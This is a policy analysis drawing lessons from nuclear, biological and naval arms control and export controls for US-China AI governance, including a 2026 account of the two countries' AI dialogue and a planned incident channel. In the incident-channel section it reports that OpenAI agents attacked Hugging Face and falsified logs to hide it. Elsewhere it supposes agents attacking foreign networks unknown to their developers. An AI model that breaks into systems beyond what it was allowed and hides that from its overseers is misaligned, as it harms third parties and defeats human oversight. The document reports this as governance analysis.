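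The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and its history shows how much a state can hide without them. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat. Other countries could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

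Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If other Soviet officials thought the same, inspections in both countries could have removed one of their reasons for cheating. Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets.

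### Since New START expired

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, stopped sharing the data the treaty required. Both countries said they were still keeping to the limits.

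Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). China has little reason to join, because a cap near its present level would keep it far behind the other two countries. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so a cap near the American level would not restrain it.

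In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and the Arms Control Association found no steps towards limits in their statement (*China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

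The three presidents repeated a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says the original declaration helped prepare the way for the INF Treaty two years later. But repeating the sentence does not always lead to an agreement. The five recognised nuclear powers did so in January 2022, shortly before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. More promisingly, Xi's statement in Shenzhen omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, although he may not have meant anything by this.

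### Which conditions helped?

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare many more cases, from papal bans on the crossbow to treaties on landmines. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often when the weapon is not especially valuable. Most countries have renounced chemical weapons, for example, while the nuclear powers have kept weapons that cause far more suffering. The US–Soviet treaties did limit valuable weapons, but they left each side with more than enough to destroy the other. Simple rules, few parties and reliable checks also help. A treaty's legal status seems to matter less. The superpowers, for example, refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement.

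Rough equality appears to make bargaining easier. SALT I came after the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that parity might have made a balanced deal easier to find in 1946. Yet Japan accepted three fifths of the American allowance in 1922 and stayed in the treaty for almost 15 years. In return, it got greater security in its own waters and avoided a race it could not afford. An unequal limit can therefore last while the weaker side gets something else it values.

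The American atomic monopoly did not make Stalin more willing to accept limits, though he had other reasons to refuse. This is some evidence against the claim that China would accept limits on AI if the United States were far ahead. The Washington treaty is a better precedent for getting China to accept second place, but the United States got Japan to agree by giving up the right to fortify its bases in Guam and the Philippines.

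The contrast between battleships and biological weapons suggests that visible weapons are easier to limit. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an exception. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and satellites cannot detect what a laser was designed to do. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban successful so far, but armies had little need for these weapons.

Mutual vulnerability gives each side a reason to hold back, but accidents can end that restraint. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. Then, in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler launched the Blitz. An AI agreement could collapse similarly if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without its developer's knowledge. The rival would need a quick way to find out whether the attack was deliberate,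 such as a hotline.

Leaders also need domestic support. John F. Kennedy won military support for the test ban by promising an active programme of underground tests. But concessions that win support at home can make a deal unacceptable abroad. Harry Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and Baruch then made the American plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. A president who won over opponents of an AI agreement by promising to keep every export control might face the same problem.

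### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) notes that some experts value the comparison between AI and nuclear history as a guide to strategic competition, while others think it distracts from what is new about AI. The comparison works better for the largest training runs than for AI in general.

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to checking training runs that need thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. For example, states might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. His optimism depends on methods for inspecting chips without exposing secrets, which are still unfinished.

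Private companies lead AI development, while states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. Private shipyards built many of the battleships of the 1920s, but only navies bought them, so a government could stop construction by cancelling its orders. AI companies have millions of customers besides governments, so a government that signed an AI treaty would have to make them obey it. They would also have more reason to lobby against the treaty than the shipyards did, because they would have more to lose.

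Civilian uses also make AI harder to define, and restricting it would mean giving up more benefits. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to 19th-century states agreeing not to industrialise. Those states did agree to limit particular weapons, such as poison gas, without restricting chemistry. A cap on training runs would be similarly narrow, but it would still delay useful products because the same model can write commercial software, help with medical research and break into computer networks.

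Technology often changes faster than treaties can. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, which used canisters, was technically legal. The problem is worse for AI because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed for a given level of performance on one image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that rate held during talks as long as SALT I, which took two and a half years, a compute limit proposed on the first day would allow about ten times as much effective training by the last.

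A more basic difference is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and know that it was gone, but deleting a model proves little because a copy may exist elsewhere. A trained model is more like a germ culture, since a small hidden sample is enough to start again. A military can also change its software after inspectors leave, so they cannot rely on what they saw. Limits are therefore much easier to enforce before training, which takes a large supply of chips, than after it.

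Cheating may also bring a larger gain with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. A hundred secret warheads would have given either side about 6% more than New START allowed and would not have let it disarm the other. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. In the earlier example of a hidden training run, the cheater used ten times the permitted compute, and nobody can be sure the resulting model would give only a small advantage.

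Restraint could be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons. The main danger from a nuclear arsenal is that somebody will decide to use it, while the risk of losing control of AI gives even a developer with no rivals a reason to slow down. But governments would have to accept that this risk is real on less obvious evidence than they had in 1946, when they knew what atomic bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even that evidence was not enough for Stalin, who, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, did not seem to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race.

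## How have states combined technology denial with cooperation before?

In the summer of 1946, while Baruch was presenting his plan for international control of atomic energy, the US Congress was finishing a law to keep American atomic knowledge from other countries. Governments have combined denial with negotiation many times since. Denial alone usually slowed a determined state but didn't stop it. Denial held up better when the states that went without the technology got something in return, as most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

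### Cutting off an ally

Britain had helped the United States build the wartime atomic bomb, and Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in writing to keep sharing the technology. The Senate had not seen these agreements when Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses existed. Anyone who passed on secret data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such law if he had seen the wartime agreement.

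The act left room for cooperation, because a later treaty would override any part that conflicted with it. But the talks on the Baruch Plan failed, and Congress never made the declaration. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952, using some of what its scientists had learned in America. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, had already tested one in 1949. American secrecy therefore failed to stop the Soviet Union, the rival that Congress worried about most, and gave Britain another reason to start its own programme.

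Congress relaxed the rules in stages. Public Law 235 (1951) allowed the government to share some secret data, and a new act in 1954 went further. Full cooperation came only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed U.S. officials. The U.S. Code still requires partners in such exchanges to make "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. The 1958 law also reserved the most sensitive weapons information for allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Britain regained access by developing technology that the United States had refused to share, so the policy ended up rewarding progress towards a bomb.

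### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that countries with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and the United States supplied reactors and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. American agreements now have stricter conditions, according to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*. Partners must accept IAEA safeguards, and they need American consent to enrich or reprocess the material they receive, because either process can produce the explosive for a bomb.

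The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned this exchange into a general bargain. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members join as states without nuclear weapons.

| Article | What members promise |
|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons will not make or acquire them |
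| III | Those states will accept IAEA inspections, and exporters will require safeguards on what they supply |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those that can will help others to do so |
| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race soon and to disarm |

When two neighbours are in a stag hunt, each is willing to go without a bomb if the other does. The treaty's inspections also offer each of them evidence that the other is holding back.

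The American and Soviet governments worked out much of the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together, because neither wanted more nuclear powers. The two rivals cooperated to deny a technology to others, and neither had to give up any weapons immediately. That was much easier than getting one of them to accept being denied the technology. China joined the treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power.

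In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but American protection, the cost of a weapons programme and domestic politics also kept countries from building bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

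India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, exposed a weakness in Atoms for Peace. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. Both countries had required India to promise peaceful use, but the IAEA did not inspect the reactor. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

In response, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed on common rules for nuclear sales. These exporters became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The rules made it harder for a buyer to play one seller off against another, but many developing countries complained that the sellers had added restrictions without them, contrary to the spirit of Article IV.

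Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India went on to build reactors based on the Canadian design. India's civil programme grew slowly, but the country tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In 2008 the United States persuaded the nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their ban on sales to countries that refuse full inspections. India got civil technology while keeping its weapons, which made giving up weapons in exchange for that technology look like a worse bargain to the countries that had done so.

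Those countries have a larger complaint about Article VI, which sets no deadline for disarmament. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers are modernising or expanding their forces. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that they had to conclude disarmament negotiations, not just hold them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it. A 2025 task force report from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the NPT "already stressed".

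An AI agreement that asked countries to give up something immediately in return for benefits at an unspecified date would invite the same complaint.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, offered no such bargain to the countries it restricted. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used it to coordinate an embargo on exports of strategic goods to communist countries. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that officials met weekly in Paris and had to agree unanimously before a member could sell an embargoed item. CoCom rested on no treaty and could not punish a member that ignored its decisions.

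At first, American aid held the embargo together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

The embargo raised Soviet costs. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) cites intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for technology it obtained illegally. Soviet documents acquired by French intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union met only about a third of its requirements each year. Yet 70% of the Western items it sought and obtained were under some form of control. The assessment concluded that controls rarely stopped such a well-funded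 effort completely.

It is unclear how much the embargo delayed Soviet technology. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA report that put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind American ones. The CIA thought controls were only "possibly" a factor and mainly blamed poor production and management. Soviet industry often struggled to use the technology it acquired. Years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

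In the best-known leak, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union in the early 1980s with restricted machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. According to Galeev and Sastry, Japanese officials had registered the machines as older, unrestricted models, while Norwegian officials had listed Kongsberg's equipment as spare parts for a civilian site. The suppliers kept updating the software at Soviet facilities until 1984. An employee of a Japanese trading company that helped arrange the deal exposed it, and it became a public scandal in 1987.

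The sale was worth about $17 million. Some in Washington put the damage at $30 billion, but Merton notes that they assumed the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines. The true cost is unknown. The case shows how much one small sale could matter, while most of the licensing system's effort went elsewhere. One customs officer complained, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," and the National Academies panel found that 90% of American licence applications were for exports to non-communist countries.

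### Trade controls during détente

The embargo continued while the superpowers negotiated arms treaties, but its strictness varied with their political relations. CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $124 million in 1972, the year the superpowers signed SALT I. In 1977 it approved $214 million. American companies, which led the world in computers, made about half the requests. The United States stopped supporting exceptions for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

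Congress also tried to use trade as a bargaining tool. In 1974 it made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the condition in January 1975 and cancelled a trade agreement it had signed in 1972. The offer may have failed partly because Congress added a public demand about Soviet domestic policy to a deal the two governments had already made.

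A state under embargo may still sign arms treaties, as the Soviet Union did with SALT I and the INF Treaty while CoCom was in force. But those treaties limited weapons it could already build in large numbers, while the embargo covered other goods. With AI, the United States would be denying China advanced chips while negotiating limits on how China uses them, so Beijing would find it harder to treat the chip controls as separate from the negotiations.

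CoCom also had advantages that the United States now lacks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that enforcement was easier because the two blocs traded little. Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet computers hardly sold even within the Eastern bloc, whereas China has large export markets and can recruit foreign engineers.

### Sharing locks with a rival

States have sometimes shared safety technology while withholding the weapon itself. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. American officials kept the designs secret but described the idea publicly, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider using something similar.

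A lock on a nuclear weapon does not make it more powerful, and the country that shares the idea also benefits, because it might be the target of an unauthorised launch. But the detailed design of a lock can reveal how a warhead works. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly refused a Chinese request for help with such locks for this reason. A simple idea can be shared in a speech, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust.

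The same distinction applies to AI. Labs can warn rivals about an incident, or share a test for dangerous behaviour, without revealing much about how to build a better model. Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably are harder to separate from capability because they also make the model more useful.

Better safety can also make racing more attractive. In the earlier example, joint restraint was worth 6 to each side, and racing alone was worth 5 when it carried a 50% risk of catastrophe. If shared safety methods cut that risk to 30%, racing alone would be worth 7, and a stag hunt could become a prisoner's dilemma. Two sides that were already racing would still gain, because cutting the risk of their joint race from 60% to 40% would raise each side's expected payoff from 1.6 to 2.4. Sharing safety methods is therefore clearly worthwhile if a race is under way, but rivals that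 are holding back may also need firmer limits on their pace.

### Delay, substitution and compensation

| Denied party | What it was offered | Could it build its own? | Effect of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946–58 | Little until it had its own weapons | Yes | An independent programme, and perhaps some delay |
| Most NPT members | Civil technology, inspected neighbours and a promise of disarmament | Some could have | Most never built a bomb |
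| India after 1974 | Little until the 2008 exemption | Yes | A slower civil programme and more domestic production |
| Soviet bloc under CoCom | Occasional exceptions, and more trade during détente | Partly | Higher costs, smuggling and copying |

Britain and India already had scientists who could do the work, so denial pushed them towards domestic production. Compensation seems to have helped most with countries that were undecided about building a bomb. China is closer to Britain and India than to those countries, because it already has leading AI labs and a large chip programme.

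Denial can also help competitors in third countries. Merton describes how American controls from 1999, meant to keep satellite technology from China, strengthened European manufacturers. The American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Other changes in the market may explain part of the fall, and the 1995 figure predates the controls by four years.

### Nuclear models for AI

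Several proposals would turn chip controls into something closer to the NPT. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) draws on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing controls and work alongside an inspection agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the NPT and the IAEA as precedents for binding rules on compute.

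*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that governments, not the IAEA, enforce export controls, sometimes through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so an AI agency would likewise depend on the countries that make chips and chipmaking tools. The paper also warns that companies might capture the agency.

Another objection is that a club of advanced countries would make the gap between them and everyone else permanent, as critics say the NPT has done. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also cites Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

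These proposals would also have to define China's status. If China joined as one of the recognised AI powers, it and the United States could jointly limit the spread of dangerous systems, much as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. But China would have to restrict its own open models and would expect access to advanced chips. If the United States and its allies instead denied China the technology, Beijing would see the agreement as more like CoCom.

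States would need to share benefits they could later withdraw, such as reactor fuel under the NPT or rented computing power for AI, rather than model weights, which nobody can recall once a country has downloaded them.

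## How far have the United States and China got?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit how capable their models become or how fast their labs develop them. Neither country has yet given the other a benefit in exchange for restraint on AI.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

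Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first joint commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments wrote in their accounts of the meeting that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because a leader has little to gain from handing that decision to a machine, whatever the rival does, and the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022. It can therefore last without inspections, but it is weak evidence that either country would give up something it wants.

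Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, as the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, disclosed. Neither government's account of the talks explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the summit's outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

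Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI again in New York on 20 September, during talks mainly about trade (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later, and each government published a list of results. The White House's wording (quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*) is almost the same as China's (in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI", but the subject is the same because Trump uses his term for AI in general. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026". Neither government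 mentioned training runs, model capabilities or the pace of development in its passage on AI.

Bessent described a third kind of cooperation on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared tests could help the two governments agree on which models are dangerous, but each could still release a model that failed unless they also agreed on how to respond to a failure.

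In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US government broadcaster VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks, and Xinhua did not report one. The military promise would carry more weight if the Chinese foreign ministry publicly confirmed it, as it did in May with what Bessent said about the dialogue.

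Bessent also left the scope of the promise unclear. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applied it to "any military decisions" that AI makes and then only to launching a "major military operation". The first version would require a person to take part in each drone strike, while under the second a general could order an offensive and leave the drones to choose their targets.

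This promise would be harder to keep than the one about nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their opponents. If removing people from decisions makes an army faster, each side has a reason to do it and to fear that the other will. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

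On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Date | Step | Where it appears | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts | Limit on use |
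| May 2026 | Plan for an AI dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry briefing | Talk |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Both governments' lists | Talk |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | Both governments' lists | Notice of incidents |
| 10 November 2026 | Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech | Shared testing practice, expected but not yet agreed |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Limit on use |
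| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference | Unknown |

None of these steps limits AI development. The two limits on use apply to armed forces, so both countries could respect them fully while their labs raced.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent said before the trip that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, and the presidents did discuss AI there. If their conversation counts as the exchange, both governments kept their word. But Xinhua reported no separate session between officials, and Bessent mentioned none in his published remarks afterwards. A conversation between presidents could not have covered much technical detail on testing or incidents.

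### How an incident channel would work

When the White House announced the channel, nobody had said which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. Specialists interviewed by VOA explained what the channel would need.

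A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, therefore thinks both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 already has such a rule, but large developers report to a state office and have up to 15 days to report most critical incidents, while a useful warning to Beijing might have to arrive within hours.

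Even a strict reporting rule would not help if a company did not know what its own systems had done. According to VOA, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report says the attack took place on 11–13 July and the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have spent a week guessing who was behind the attack, and nobody in Washington would have been able to explain it.

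The two governments would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent broke into a system and only copied files, the incident might meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Raising the threshold would reduce the risk that trivial warnings obscure important ones, but it could also exclude the small intrusions that look most like spying.

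The people who receive the warnings must also be able to understand them. Triolo proposes dedicated technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. So far, the most prominent officials in the talks have been Bessent and He, who also handle trade. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the staff would need direct access to them.

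A warning can reveal secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do or which weakness let it into a network. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. They could limit the first message to the time of the incident, the networks affected and whether the agent was still active. This would leave out the model's code and the method of attack, though the victim would probably want to know the method to repair its systems.

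The channel is most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose a government finds foreign AI agents in its power grid and thinks there is a 50% chance they are there by accident. It believes its rival would send a warning after 90% of accidents, but would also send a false one to cover up 30% of attacks. A warning would raise the government's estimate of the chance of an accident to 75%. If it believed its rival would lie about 90% of attacks, the warning would leave the estimate at 50%.

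In the first case, if no warning came, the government would lower its estimate of the chance of an accident to 12.5%. A working channel could therefore make a real accident look more hostile if the developer had not noticed it yet. The two governments could reduce this risk by also using the channel to ask questions, and by accepting "we do not know yet" as an answer.

Crisis calls also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could help if it required each side to respond.

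An incident channel does almost nothing to reduce the incentive to race. It does not require a lab to disclose a training run, so it would not reveal a breach of an agreement on the pace of development. It also does not reduce what a country could gain by racing alone. It might make racing slightly more attractive, because an accident during a race would be less likely to start a conflict.

The dialogue could do more to ease the race by showing each government whether the other also fears losing control of AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks. A government can easily claim to be worried just to slow its rival down, so detailed evidence about incidents would make such claims more convincing.

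### What each government wants

Trump objects to international rules but not to every deal with China. He told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In an interview that week, he also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. The two statements are consistent if he would accept rules that he and Xi wrote themselves. A limit on the pace of development would be harder for him to accept. He repeated to reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and someone who believes that will see a slowdown mainly as a risk of losing.

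Bessent treats safety and competition as separate issues. He said the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, the Chinese economist Cui Fan fairly concludes that Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

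China has not offered to slow down either. Its commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September essay, and its officials usually mention safety together with growth. Guo Jiakun, for example, called on the two countries to promote the "development and governance" of AI. Xi said in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. His call for human control could justify slower development, but he has not publicly said that it does.

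China prefers to pursue global AI rules through bodies in which it has many partners. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Asia Times reports that in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South. These plans emphasise wider access to AI and a larger role for developing countries in governing it. They would help Chinese companies find users abroad, but they would not cap the training of frontier models.

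The British prime minister has called for a global pact. The United States is unlikely to join one soon because Trump opposes "globalist" rules, and a pact without the United States would not bind most of the leading labs.

Several analysts think the current relationship allows little more than talks and warnings. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said that the modest results in September might be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He argued that cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Goldstein and Salib think a close race makes cooperation easier, because nearly equal rivals have the most to gain by stopping. The outcome in September fits McGuire's view better, but it did not test Goldstein and Salib's, because neither country had proposed an agreement to stop.

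Chinese analysts are also cautious. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expects no substantive change from summits and warns against "excessive illusions", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see a fight inside the US government and did not know whom to talk to. Bessent's position may add to the confusion. He is the lead American official on relations with China, but his department also helped write the November restrictions on remote access to chips, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes.

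The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. One of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on AI chips too. The new Congress might therefore be more willing to slow American labs, but stricter chip controls could make China less willing to negotiate.

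Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could put the military promise in writing there, or define which incidents each side must report, without asking any lab to slow down.
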